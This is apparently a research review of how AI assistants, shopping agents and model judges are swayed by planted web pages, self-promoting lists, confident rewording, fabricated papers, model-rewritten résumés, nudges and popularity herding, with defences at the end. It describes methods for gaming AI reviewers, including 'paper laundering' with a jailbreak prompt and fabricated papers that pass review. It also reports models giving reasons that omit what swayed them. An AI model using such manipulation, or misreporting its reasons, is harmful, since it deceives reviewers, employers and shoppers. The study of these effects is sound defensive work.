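The experiment with Morrowen, a fictitious deodorant, is closer to a commercial test. According to it-daily's *Experiment on the AI recommendation shelf*, the marketer Deana Burke bought a web address for $11.25 in July 2026, built a three-page site in about an hour and published one post on Substack. She used no fake reviews or paid coverage. The site named ingredients such as colloidal oatmeal and magnesium hydroxide, and compared magnesium with baking soda for sensitive skin.

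The e-commerce technology company Dataiads reports that the first citation came after about three weeks. ChatGPT then put Morrowen first in all four answers to two very specific queries, once directly above a clinically tested brand. In 13 broader queries, the established brand Native stayed dominant. According to Dataiads, Claude and Gemini never named Morrowen, but MediaPost's *Phony Deodorant Brand Is Quickly Recommended By AI* (2026) mentions recommendations from ChatGPT "and other LLMs".

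Because real deodorants were available, the assistant did choose Morrowen over competitors. But Burke had only one version of the site, so the test can't separate the effect of the site's wording from the effect of its close match to two unusual requests. A shopper who asked for exactly those ingredients might reasonably have wanted such a product if it had existed.

The failures on general queries fit a wider pattern. In Sharma's (2026) study of 112 start-ups, which Martinez reviews, ChatGPT recognised 99.4% of their products by name but mentioned them in only 3.32% of answers to general requests. For Perplexity, the figures were 94.3% and 8.29%. Guerra and colleagues included the planted idea in every question, but a person asking about the Cactus Gravity Protocol has already heard of it. Their tests therefore provide little evidence about whether a new lamp would appear when someone asks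 for a good lamp.

A gap can still do harm when people have a reason to search for what is missing. Futurism reports that ChatGPT recommended fraudulent copies of the website of Russell & Bromley, a British shoe and handbag retailer that went into administration in January 2026. The official site had disappeared, but customers were still looking for it. Gaps can also fill without anyone planning it. In Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop* (2026), Lily Ray writes that Perplexity reported a Google search update that never happened, citing AI-generated posts on two marketing agencies' blogs.

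### Self-published "best of" lists

Germain's page also followed a common marketing format, the list in which the publisher recommends itself. CUHK Business School in Hong Kong describes brands that covertly publish articles on the ten best products in a market and give their own product disproportionate attention. For example, a lamp maker could publish "The 10 best desk lamps of 2026" on a blog that appears independent and put its own lamp first.

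Such a list might influence an assistant for three reasons. Its title closely matches the request "what are the best desk lamps?", and relevance to the question was the strongest influence in the experiments by Wan and colleagues. It also supplies a ready-made ranking. Finally, it looks like a third party's judgement, which tended to influence models more than a seller's praise of itself.

None of the live tests isolates the effect of the format. Germain's list had no competition, but a list of desk lamps would compete with lists from magazines and large shops, whose well-known names may give them an advantage. Researchers could isolate the format's effect by publishing the same facts as a list and as an ordinary product page, on equally visible sites, and comparing how often assistants recommend the product.

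Under Martinez's four tests, a covert list fails on disclosure even if every fact in it is correct. A comparison on the lamp maker's own site shows who wrote it, and could pass if it described the rival lamps fairly. But if the assistant repeats the ranking without naming the lamp maker as its source, the reader doesn't get that disclosure.

### Telling an effect from ordinary variation

Asking an assistant the same question again often gives a different answer. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports a study of 11,573 AI answers in which roughly half the recommended brands changed between two responses to the same question on several major platforms. Martinez reports that Schulte and colleagues compared the sources in repeated answers from four AI search systems. Of the sources that appeared in at least one of two answers, only 34% to 42% appeared in both, and the overlap was similar whether the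 answers came from the same day or different days.

Changes to web pages do not explain most of this variation. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) found that the content of the cited pages stayed largely the same while the citations varied. *Ask Again* (2026) found that lists of recommendations differed even between answers with the same sources and search query. It also distinguishes being cited from being recommended. For example, an assistant may cite a lamp maker's buying guide and then recommend another company's lamp.

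Because of this variation, a seller can easily credit a rewrite with a change that would have happened anyway. Suppose an assistant cites a page in 20% of answers, and the seller checks ten answers before a rewrite and ten after. Even if the rewrite does nothing, the measured citation rate will rise by 20 percentage points or more about one time in five. To detect a real increase from 20% to 28% reliably, the seller would need about 440 independent answers before the rewrite and 440 after.

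Those answers should come from many different prompts, since repeating one prompt shows only how the model responds to that prompt. Niche sellers may need even more answers. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search on Reddit, found that sources changed more between identical queries when the community was small.

A gain may also fade. In a study also reviewed by Martinez, Kirsten and colleagues found that Google's AI Overviews had only 18% of their pages in common across two months, compared with 45% for ordinary Google results. Tracking some unedited pages over the same period would help the seller separate the effect of the rewrite from changes in the assistant. But assistants can be slow to drop a source. When Liu and colleagues deleted their articles after 11 days, Doubao kept citing the made-up concept until the test ended four days later.

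### Evidence on traffic

Few studies measure the visits or sales that publishers and sellers ultimately want. In *Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth* (2026), Watanabe and Nakayashiki examined 47 weeks of visits from ChatGPT to a website that had optimised some of its pages. Total visits grew 5.7-fold, but visits to the unoptimised pages grew 3.5-fold as more people used ChatGPT, so most of the growth cannot have come from the optimisation.

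The researchers therefore tracked the ratio of visits between treated and untreated pages. It rose 1.82-fold when the changes took effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.31 to 2.54. But the ratio had already been rising by 2.7% a week, enough to double it in the 26 weeks before the changes. The estimate accounts for that trend, but the trend is uncertain because the history is short and volatile.

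As a placebo test, they ran the same analysis on dates before the changes. It produced shifts as large as 1.92-fold, and the observed jump could have been due to chance (p = 0.16). They call the effect "suggestive". The evidence also comes from a single website, and the treated pages may have differed from the others in ways that affected their growth.

Martinez found one other estimate from a working product, a 20% increase in traffic at Pinterest compared with a control group. The report on this result gives too little detail about group sizes, how Pinterest assigned pages to the groups and the uncertainty of the result to support a general estimate. Pinterest also introduced several changes together, so the increase cannot be credited to rewriting alone.

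## Research papers, job applications and answers judged by models

A model judge reads every submission it receives, whereas a web page has to turn up in a search before a model reads it. If the judge scores each submission alone against a threshold, a higher score helps even when no rival is in the prompt. Submitters often know the criteria, because conferences publish reviewing guidelines and employers publish job adverts. They can also ask a similar model for a verdict and revise the text before submitting it.

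A higher score after an edit is justified only if the edit made real merit easier to see, not if it hid a defect or merely matched the judge's preferences.

### How much a model's review counts

Conferences that run their own AI reviewers give them little formal weight. AAAI, an association of AI researchers, plans to use AI reviews for its 2027 conference. These reviews will not include ratings or recommendations, and human reviewers will see them only after submitting their own. ECIS's *FAQ* describes a similar tool for a 2027 information systems conference. Editors there should give the tool's feedback less weight than human reviews.

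A model has more influence when a human reviewer submits its output. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, report that a classifier labelled 21% of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, as AI-generated. At least 41% of papers received one or more of these reviews. ICLR held reviewers responsible for whatever they posted, and the AI ratings presumably reached the decision-makers with the rest. The AI ratings were less informative than human ratings. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, the average human rating would be higher for the accepted paper 82% of the time, compared with 71% for the average AI rating.

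Some conferences restrict reviewers' use of models. The University of Warwick's *reviewer guidelines* for the AAMAS 2027 conference forbid AI-generated evaluations and scores. ICML's *LLM Policy* for 2026 let reviewers choose between a complete ban and limited use, which excluded asking a model for a paper's strengths and weaknesses. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* reports that 506 reviewers who had accepted the ban used models in 795 reviews. ICML rejected 497 submissions as a result. Authors therefore can't rule out a model's influence even where the rules forbid using one.

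### Papers with no research behind them

In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write AI research papers around invented data, using five strategies to make them convincing. Three OpenAI models from 2025 (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) reviewed the papers. To set acceptance thresholds, the researchers had the same models review 200 real ICLR submissions. A cutoff at an average score of 7 came closest to matching the conference's 32% acceptance rate. Real papers that scored at least 6.67 had an estimated chance of 50% or more of being accepted by the conference. The table gives the share of fabricated papers that reached each threshold.

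| Strategy | Score of at least 7 | Score of at least 6.67 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim extraordinary improvements | 67.0% | 82.0% |
| Add detailed but invented statistics | 53.5% | 69.7% |
| Polish the writing and layout | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| Hide a gap in a proof | 35.4% | 53.5% |
| Compare only with convenient rivals | 32.0% | 49.0% |
| All five together | 52.0% | 69.0% |

The headline figure of 82% comes from the looser threshold and from papers that claimed extraordinary results. The reviewers wrongly believed those claims, as with the false endorsements in BiasRecBench. The papers' polish comes closest to a pure presentation effect, but the experiment included no unpolished fabricated papers, so it can't show how much difference the polish made.

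All the strategies helped to hide the fact that nobody had run any experiments. A reviewer that sees only the text can't check this directly, though it can notice suspicious signs. o3 raised integrity concerns about 26% to 51% of papers, depending on the strategy, but still gave acceptance-level scores to between 26% and 52% of the papers it had flagged. The other two models raised concerns about fewer than 10% of papers. An editor who read only o3's scores, and not its comments, would have missed many of its warnings.

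### Rewording real papers

*Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested how writing style affects model reviews of 504 ICLR 2026 submissions, half of them accepted. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper once in a confident style and once in a cautious one, with instructions to preserve the scientific content. Six models then reviewed each version separately, and the researchers counted a score above 4.5 out of 10 as acceptance.

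| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Only confident version accepted | Only cautious version accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 36% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 19.6% | 7.9% |

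Gemma and Qwen scored nearly every paper well above the threshold, so their preference for confidence rarely changed a decision. Claude's average score was close to 4.5, where a small change in score is most likely to change the decision.

Some decisions would have changed by chance. The researchers also rewrote the papers in styles typical of native and non-native English writers. No reviewer significantly preferred either style, but Claude still accepted only the native version of 7.5% of papers and only the non-native version of 8.5%. Claude's 21% for confident writing is far above those rates, while Gemini's 15.1% is only slightly above its own background rate of 11%.

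An author who already writes normally has less to gain from sounding more confident than the table suggests, because the cautious versions contained 13.6 hedges, such as "may" or "appears", per thousand words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions. All six models scored the cautious versions lower than the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma scored the confident versions significantly higher.

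The rewrites also probably changed some claims. In an example from the researchers' introduction, the original says that papers in different styles "also differ" in content and quality. The confident version says they "invariably" differ, a stronger claim that needs stronger evidence. Most of the preference seems to come from the judge's taste, but removing a justified "may" hides a real limitation.

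### Rehearsing with a model reviewer

Baumann and colleagues gave a model a paper's source file and an AI review of it, then asked for a new version in a single pass, with no human checking the result. This "paper laundering", as they call it, cost about $0.25 per paper. Across 60 papers, four prompts, two rewriting models and three reviewing models, scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. One of the prompts told the rewriter to jailbreak the reviewer, which goes beyond ordinary editing, but scores rose significantly in nearly every combination.

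The gains were larger with GPT reviewers than with Claude Sonnet 4.5, probably because GPT models had done the rewriting. But Claude also raised more scores than it lowered, so a submitter can benefit from rehearsing without knowing which model will judge.

Most of the edits changed only style. The rewriters added both emphatic words such as "robust" and more hedges, so hedging doesn't always lower a score when combined with other changes. Some of the more substantial edits added interpretations that the results did not support. Others may have cleared up real confusion, since the rewriters had read the reviewer's complaints. Scores from human experts who had read both versions would help distinguish real clarifications from unsupported additions.

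*LLM-REVal* (2025) also revised papers in response to model reviews. The average score rose from 5.66 to 6.02 for 35 rejected human-written papers, and from 5.79 to 6.09 for 22 rejected model-written papers. Revision may not account for the whole rise. Model reviewers' scores vary somewhat between reviews, so some of the rejected papers probably received low first scores by chance and would have scored higher in a second round without any changes.

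### Models that prefer model-written résumés

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) started with 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were common. The researchers removed the summary at the top of each résumé, and several models wrote replacements from the rest of the document. Each model then saw the applicant's summary beside its own, without the rest of the résumé, and chose the stronger one. The researchers randomised the order to limit position bias, and asked the models to keep their summaries within the typical length of human ones to limit verbosity bias.

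Their measure of self-preference is the difference between two selection rates:

bias = Pr(judge picks its own summary) − Pr(judge picks the other summary)

After controls for quality, the five larger models had a bias of 67 to 82 percentage points towards their own summaries. GPT-4o's bias was 82 points, which means that it would pick its own summary 91% of the time and the applicant's 9%. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) understates this result by describing it as models favouring their own résumés 67% to 82% of the time.

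To control for quality, Xu and colleagues used a regression to adjust for features such as length, tone, grammar and the summary's similarity to the rest of the résumé, and asked 18 people to compare 30 pairs of summaries each. The three models in this comparison consistently chose their own summaries, even when people thought the applicant's was better.

Neither control is complete, because the measured features only approximate quality and the human sample was small. The models had also read the whole résumé before writing, so a new summary could mention a qualification that the applicant had left for a later section. A judge that sees only summaries may rightly favor that summary, but an employer who reads the full résumé learns nothing new from it. When the researchers had the models polish the applicants' own summaries instead, the preference weakened but remained, so added facts are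 unlikely to be the whole explanation.

"Self-preference" may be the wrong name for much of this effect. When models compared their own summaries with another model's, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own by 12 to 15.5 points after the regression controls, GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's, and Llama 3.3 70B showed little preference. When quality was measured by human ratings, none of the three significantly favoured its own summaries. An applicant may therefore gain more from using any capable model than from guessing which one the employer uses.

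To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues had a model shortlist four of ten résumés, two versions for each of five candidates. The model-written versions were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. However, each résumé competed against another with the same qualifications, which gives style more influence than it would have among applicants with different qualifications.

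### When the judge also sees the CV

Pagan and colleagues studied a more realistic case, in which every applicant uses AI. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine models scored them from 1 to 10. When the judges saw only the letters, using Gemini 3.5 Flash helped candidates most, raising scores by an average of 0.45 points, and using Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that runs on a laptop, hurt them most, lowering scores by an average of 0.53. When the judges also saw the CV, the largest advantage fell to 0.12 points. By comparison, the stronger half of the candidates scored 2.25 points higher than the weaker half on their CVs alone.

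Even small differences can affect who makes a shortlist. When all candidates used the same model to write, ordinary variation in the scores pushed about two of the 25 stronger candidates out of the top half. In the worst case, where the stronger candidates used Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2, the mismatch pushed out another 1.8.

The wording of an application can also change a decision without consistently favouring any one style. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, wrote résumés for 102 invented candidates in five ways, including bullet points, prose, padded text and text with the errors that file conversion can introduce. An automatic check confirmed that the résumés kept the required facts. Changing the presentation of both candidates in a pair altered the comparison between them 28.5%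 to 45.6% of the time, depending on the model.

These figures include cases where a tie became a preference or the reverse, so they overstate how often the winner changed. The models were also small, with at most eight billion parameters. For one of them, conversion errors were the most disruptive change, altering the outcome of 47% of comparisons. Applicants therefore benefit from submitting a cleanly readable file, which also helps the judge assess their real merit.

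### Plausible explanations for wrong answers

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations can mislead even a judge that sees the evidence for itself. Fourteen models saw a medical image, chart or other picture, a question about it and a proposed answer, and judged whether the answer was correct. The researchers kept the picture, question and answer fixed and added different explanations. Some gave a plain justification, some set out step-by-step reasoning, and others used one of 41 persuasion techniques.

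| | No explanation | Plain justification | Step-by-step reasoning | Persuasive argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4% | 29.7% | 28.6% | 29.9% |
| Correct answers rejected | 23.3% | 12.6% | 11.7% | 12.6% |

The explanations made the judges more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong. Cai and colleagues describe this with two quantities from signal detection theory:

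d′ = z(wrong answers rejected) − z(correct answers rejected)

c = ½ × [z(wrong answers rejected) + z(correct answers rejected)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, with 50% at zero. A higher d′ means the judge distinguishes right from wrong answers better, while a lower c means it accepts answers more readily. With the averages in the table, a plain justification raises d′ only from 0.54 to 0.61 but lowers c from −0.46 to −0.84. Calculating the change for each judge separately also shows a clear shift towards acceptance and no clear change in the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

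The judges accepted more correct answers as well as more wrong ones, so overall accuracy fell by less than two points. That small drop understates the problem, because a developer who used such a judge to grade a model could get a higher score by attaching explanations to the same answers.

Explanations led the judges to accept more wrong answers only when they supported the particular answer given. Generic text made the judges slightly stricter, and an explanation written for a different question made them much stricter. The techniques with the strongest rhetoric worked no better than the others. The effect was smaller on subjects where the judges usually answered correctly. On a set of easy questions, which they could answer correctly 93% of the time, explanations lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%.

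Two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when the answers came with explanations, although on a second set of questions Luna accepted more of them, as models usually do. A correct answer deserves the better chance of acceptance that an explanation gives it, but an explanation for a wrong answer distracts the judge from the image and can hide the error.

### Writing to a rubric

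A submitter who knows which signs of quality a rubric rewards can add them without improving the work. For example, a rubric for research papers might give a point for error bars, which show how much a result varies between repeated runs, to reward researchers who repeated their experiments. A judge that checks only whether error bars are present will also give the point to a paper with invented ones. The *BadScientist* papers with invented statistics contained roughly this kind of fabrication, including precise error bars and promised links to code that did not exist, and more than half of them scored at least 7.

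A job advert works as an informal rubric. In Pagan and colleagues' study, similarity to the advert was by far the strongest predictor of a cover letter's score among 19 text features. GPT-4o-mini's letters followed the adverts most closely. They had the second-largest advantage, 0.44 points, when the judges saw only letters, but lost it when the judges also saw the CV. The researchers didn't vary similarity on its own, so its link to scores is a correlation, but the results suggest that echoing an advert helps most when the judge can't compare the letter with the applicant's record.

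Matching the criteria can be legitimate. If an advert asks for experience of managing a budget, an applicant who has it should say so in those words, because a judge might not recognise it in other words. An applicant who writes the same sentence without having the experience is hiding a defect. If the CV already states the experience clearly, repeating the advert's phrase adds no information, and any extra points come from matching the judge's style.

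Asking a judge to work through a rubric may not prevent this. Soumik's judges still favoured padded answers when they reasoned with one. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had judges compare summaries while changing only the labels, and found that misleading labels influenced both the verdicts and the stated reasons. They warn that a judge following a list of criteria can still choose its evidence to suit a preference that came from the label. The completed rubric then looks like a careful assessment even though the label influenced the result.

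## How models compare with people in responding to the same cues

People also favour items near the top of a list, trust best-seller labels and accept preselected options. An "Overall Pick" badge can double a product's share with some shopping agents, but that alone doesn't show whether a model is easier to sway than the shopper it replaces. Comparing them requires an experiment in which people and models make the same choice with the same cue. Only a few studies come close, and their results differ between cues.

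### Preselected products and customer labels

The closest match is *Who can be nudged?* by Ingendahl, Hummel and colleagues, which used a simulated online grocery shop. German participants were asked to imagine that they had invited friends to dinner and were missing six groceries. For each one, such as tomatoes or pasta, they chose between two products that had been about equally popular in a pretest. The shop preselected one of the two, labelled it as the product customers recommended most, or did both. Half the participants saw the nudge on one product and half on the other, so preferences for particular products cancelled out, and a nudge with no effect would have given the nudged product 50% of choices.

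In September 2026, *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* sent 3,600 AI agents through an English version of the same shop. The agents used a web browser and ran on six models, a larger and a smaller one from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Half of the agents had reasoning switched off, and the other half had it set to high. In November, *Nudging Decision Models* (Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with three decision models, a new kind of model that picks from a set of options without writing any text. The table gives the share of choices that went to the nudged product.

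| Who chose | Preselected | Customer label | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, first experiment (519 participants) | 62% | 58% | 71% |
| People, second experiment (1,042 participants) | 61% | 62% | 70% |
| Language-model agents, no reasoning | 92% | 96% | – |
| Language-model agents, high reasoning | 86% | 98% | – |
| Decision models | 97.5–99.9% | 75–96% | – |

The human percentages were converted from the regression estimates for a typical participant. Without a nudge, the language-model agents chose the target product about 50% of the time and the decision models 47% to 49%. Preselection multiplied people's odds of choosing a product by about 1.6 and the language-model agents' odds by 8.7. The label multiplied people's odds by 1.4 to 1.6 and the agents' by 37.

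The agents may have shown good judgement in following the label. They were buying for someone who had stated no preferences, the products were similar, and the label was probably the best evidence of quality on the page. People have their own tastes, and someone who dislikes a certain kind of bread has a good reason to ignore other customers' opinions of it. The agents' label also mentioned customer satisfaction, whereas the human version mentioned recommendations.

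Preselection is a better test of susceptibility because it carries little information about quality, although a shopper could take it as a recommendation. Most of the agents were clearly more susceptible than people. The task may explain part of this gap, since an agent told to complete a purchase could treat a preselected product as a step already done. The human participants received €0.50 and no groceries, so they had little reason to choose carefully. These differences could change the size of the gap, but their effect would have to be very large to explain all of it.

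The models also varied widely around these averages. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the preselected product every time. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept it 84% of the time without reasoning but only 48% with high reasoning, which made it less susceptible than people. Preselection had a stronger effect on the three smaller models, while the label had a stronger effect on the three larger ones. The researchers had not predicted this pattern and treat it as tentative.

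Reasoning weakened the effect of preselection and strengthened the effect of the satisfaction label. The researchers interpret this using psychologists' distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow deliberation. A simpler explanation is that an agent comparing two similar products can treat a satisfaction label as a reason to prefer one, but preselection gives it no such reason.

Ingendahl and colleagues also tried to make some participants think harder by telling them they would have to explain their choices and that experts would rate their arguments. These participants spent an average of 181 seconds in the shop, compared with 148 for the others, but the nudges worked equally well on both groups. Half a minute of extra thought is a much smaller change than turning on a model's reasoning, so the two results don't establish that deliberation works differently in people and models.

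The decision models, which don't reason in text, accepted nearly every preselected product and responded less to the label. This fits the same pattern, but the figures may exaggerate how strongly the models favoured preselection. The agent always took the option the model gave the highest probability, so even a slight preference would have decided almost every choice. Kaltenpoth and colleagues also changed the task text and the browser software, so they do not compare their figures directly with those from September.

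An agent that accepts a shop's preselected products may still resist a seller's wording. *A Cue's Hidden Price* tested Jev, one of the three decision models, with single sentences that a seller could add to a listing. Jev resisted most of them, but the strongest claims of popularity influenced it. In the grocery shop, Jev chose the preselected product 99.9% of the time.

*LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025) also found, in a different task, that models responded more strongly than people to default options, suggestions and highlighted information. The study adapted a human experiment in which participants made a series of decisions, including how to reach their choice. Standard techniques for making the models' decisions more like people's did not remove the difference.

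### What moves a hotel recommendation

The hotel audit by Baig and colleagues allows a broader but looser comparison. The table gives the average change in how often the twelve models recommended a hotel and the change in nightly price that would have had the same effect.

| Change to the hotel | Change in recommendation rate, in points | Equivalent change in nightly price |
|---|---|---|
| Guest rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 | +31.6 | $126 lower |
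| Price of $249 instead of $129 | −30.0 | – |
| Eco-certification | +11.6 | $46 lower |
| 2,100 reviews instead of 45 | +8.3 | $33 lower |
| Latest review 3 days old instead of 11 months | +1.6 | $6 lower |
| Part of a chain instead of independent | −1.8 | $7 higher |
| Management replies to reviews | +0.1 | less than $1 lower |

Rating and price matter most to travellers too, according to the human studies that Baig and colleagues cite. The experiment's results for rating and price partly reflect the ranges it used. If prices had run from $129 to $149, price would have decided far fewer recommendations.

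The agreement is less certain for the number of reviews. The models gave rating almost four times as much weight as the number of reviews, and the researchers say that this matches people, citing an analysis of earlier studies. In that analysis, a 1% higher rating went with 0.89% better hotel performance, and 1% more reviews with only 0.06%. But the hotels' ratings differed by at most 21%, while the largest number of reviews was 47 times the smallest. Over those ranges, the human figures would predict gains of about 18% from the rating and 24% from the reviews. Extending such estimates to a 47-fold difference is crude, but the models may give the number of reviews less weight than people do.

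Models and travellers differ most clearly in how they respond to eco-certification. Studies of travellers find that it affects bookings but ranks well below price and rating, and that mostly environmentally minded travellers will pay extra for it. One of the three customer types in the audit was a couple who said that sustainability mattered to them, which raised the average. But certification was also worth $39 a night when the request came from a business traveller who had not mentioned the environment. The effect varied widely between models, from 0.2 to 29.9 points, so a hotel can't assume that the assistant its customers use responds to certification as strongly as the average model.

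The line "Management responds to guest reviews" had almost no effect on the models. Baig and colleagues count this as another difference from human behaviour. But the main human study they cite found that hotels' online reputations improved after the hotels began replying to reviews. That improvement could come from better later reviews, even if travellers ignore the replies when they book. The hotel descriptions also contained no actual replies, from which a traveller might have learned how the hotel handles complaints.

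All these comparisons cover only the order of the cues' importance, because the human studies used different hotels and measures. Baig and colleagues propose showing people the same hotel descriptions, which would allow effect sizes to be compared directly.

### Position and popularity in a list of songs

In the best available comparison, position is the only cue that sways people more than models. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, from October 2026, compares 13 models with the participants in Music Lab, an experiment on popularity that Salganik, Dodds and Watts published in 2006. The participants could listen to any of 48 unfamiliar songs and download the ones they liked. The model agents saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend.

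When the songs appeared in random order, people chose early ones far more often than late ones. Most models chose almost evenly across the 48 positions; only GPT-4o mini and the small Gemma 3 4B modestly preferred songs at the top of the list. The researchers suggest that people lack the patience or attention to consider 48 songs, whereas a model receives the whole list at once. If that is the reason, the models' advantage may not carry over to an agent that has to open one page of results after another, which GPT-5.6-Sol often failed to do in the large mock shop.

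Popularity had the opposite result. In some versions of both experiments, each participant or agent could see how many earlier ones had downloaded or recommended each song. The researchers ran eight separate "worlds" with the songs in random order and eight with the most popular songs first. They measured how far the counts changed the outcome with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(i) × ln[ p(i) / q(i) ]

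Here p(i) is song i's share of all recommendations when agents can see the counts, and q(i) is its share when they cannot. The models' average divergence was about nine times that of people when songs were in random order, and four times when popular songs came first.

These ratios overstate the difference because divergence grows roughly with the square of the change. Suppose two songs would each get half the recommendations without counts. If the counts shift the split to 60–40, the divergence is 0.020. If they shift it to 80–20, a change three times as large, the divergence is 0.193, nearly ten times as large.

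Models without reasoning diverged two to three times as far as reasoning models, and GPT-5 came close to the human figure when popular songs were listed first. More capable models generally diverged less, so models newer than those tested may also herd less.

The table shows how strongly a song's popularity correlated with its appeal to agents who saw no counts, and with the choices of the first 30 agents in the same world. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

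| Group | Match with appeal, random order | Match with appeal, popular first | Match with first 30, random order | Match with first 30, popular first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Other models | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

By the first measure, reasoning models did as well as people or better. Their close match with the first 30 agents is harder to interpret because every agent in a world ran on the same model, so early and late agents would often have agreed even without seeing any counts. But shared taste can't explain the results for Gemma 3 4B. When popular songs came first, its later choices matched the first 30 agents' almost perfectly (0.998) and had little to do with the songs' appeal (0.118).

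People also recovered better from a misleading start. In 15 of the 16 human worlds with visible counts, choices in the second half followed the songs' appeal more closely than those in the first half. The models showed no consistent improvement. If shopping agents behave the same way, a seller who fakes early sales could keep the advantage longer with them than with human customers.

The researchers treat Music Lab only as a rough benchmark, since its participants heard music and could sample as many songs as they liked. A model with only titles and lyrics may have more reason to rely on popularity. When the researchers let agents sample twelve songs instead of four, the average divergence fell from 1.19 to 0.75. The researchers also note that people's preference for early songs would have made them appear to herd more when popular songs came first. The true difference between models and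 people in that condition may therefore be larger than measured.

### What a susceptibility rate leaves out

Even if a person and a model were equally easy to sway, the model's bias could do more damage because many people use the same model. Baig and colleagues showed 11 of the models they tested the same 108 sets of hotels five times each. Eight of them, including all four Claude models, recommended the same hotel every time they saw a given set. If thousands of travellers sent such a model the same request about the same five hotels, it would recommend the same hotel to all of them. A human travel agent who favours eco-certified hotels affects only that agent's clients, and other agents may have the opposite bias.

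Public assistants that search the web give more varied answers, which spreads customers over more hotels but doesn't cancel a bias. If a model picks the first of two equal hotels 60% of the time, that bias applies to all its users, and anyone who learns what influences the model can profit from all of them.

A model's bias is also easier to measure than a person's. Kaltenpoth and colleagues ran 1,800 shopping trips with decision models. Each trip cost about $0.0012 and took 5.8 seconds, for a total of a little over $2 and about three hours. Ingendahl and colleagues paid their 1,561 participants about €780 in total. Ordinary language models cost 60 to 280 times as much per trip, so testing them may save little money, but it still requires no recruitment.

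A model also starts a fresh conversation with no memory of earlier tests, so a researcher can present the same choice again with one detail changed, whereas a person would remember the first attempt. Sellers who rewrite their listings by trial and error benefit from this as well.

Test results can go out of date quickly, as they did when an update reversed Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference between rows. According to the paper on the September grocery experiment, its figures may not hold for later versions, even if a model's name stays the same. But a developer who finds a bias can correct it for every user at once, which nobody can do with human shoppers.

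The reasons models give for their choices are an uneven guide to what influenced those choices. Baig and colleagues compared how often each model's reasons mentioned a feature with how much that feature affected its choices. The rank correlation was between 0.59 and 0.85, so the reasons were broadly informative. However, the models rarely mentioned the number of reviews, which accounted for 9.4% of the total influence, and almost never mentioned list position, which accounted for 4.1%. One model mentioned whether a hotel belonged to a chain in 55% of its reasons, although this feature accounted for only 2% of the influence across all the models. Some of those mentions may simply have described the chosen hotel.

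People's explanations can be incomplete too, and models do sometimes name the cue that influenced them. In the herding study, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the songs' popularity in all of its reasoning logs. Unlike being first in a list, popularity sounds like a sensible reason for a choice, which may be why models mention it and leave out position.

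## Defences against misleading text, and the rules that apply

Models often leave out what influenced them when they explain a choice, so an operator can't rely on their explanations to catch misleading text. The operator can instead clean up the text before the model sees it, change how the model decides, or retrain the model. Shuffling and order-invariant rankers deal with position effects, and length-controlled scoring corrects for padding on leaderboards, but none of these methods stops a seller from winning a sale by claiming a false award.

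### Cleaning up listings before the model chooses

Suppose a shopping service wants to protect its agent from the claims in lamp listings. The table shows three ways to do so before the agent compares the lamps.

| Defence | Main cost | Honest seller it may hurt | How a dishonest seller could respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on only comparable facts, such as price, wattage and guarantee | Processing every listing, and losing whatever has no field | The maker of a lamp with an unusual feature | Enter false values in the fields |
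| Remove claims that the service can't verify | Searching for evidence of each claim | A small maker with happy customers but no press coverage | Plant supporting pages on other websites |
| Check awards and credentials with whoever issued them | Finding a reliable register for each one | The winner of a local prize with no online register | Buy a real but meaningless award |

Removing a page's layout but keeping its claims would achieve little, since the ACES shopping agents favoured badges even in plain data. A simpler precaution is to keep the platform's own badges in a separate field and tell the model to ignore badge names in the seller's text. This prevents sellers from benefiting by typing "Amazon's Choice" into a product title, without disadvantaging honest sellers.

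Martinez recommends that AI search systems compare several independent sources and check for conflicts of interest and unverifiable evidence. He warns that a strict filter against promotion could penalise small publishers who legitimately describe their own products, while a lenient one favours whoever can produce the most content.

### Detecting optimised text

Another approach is to detect pages rewritten to influence a model. Simple detectors look for suspicious words or for text with high perplexity, which is text that a language model predicts poorly. Martinez reports that some ordinary rewrites evade both checks, because fluent text is predictable and lacks suspicious words.

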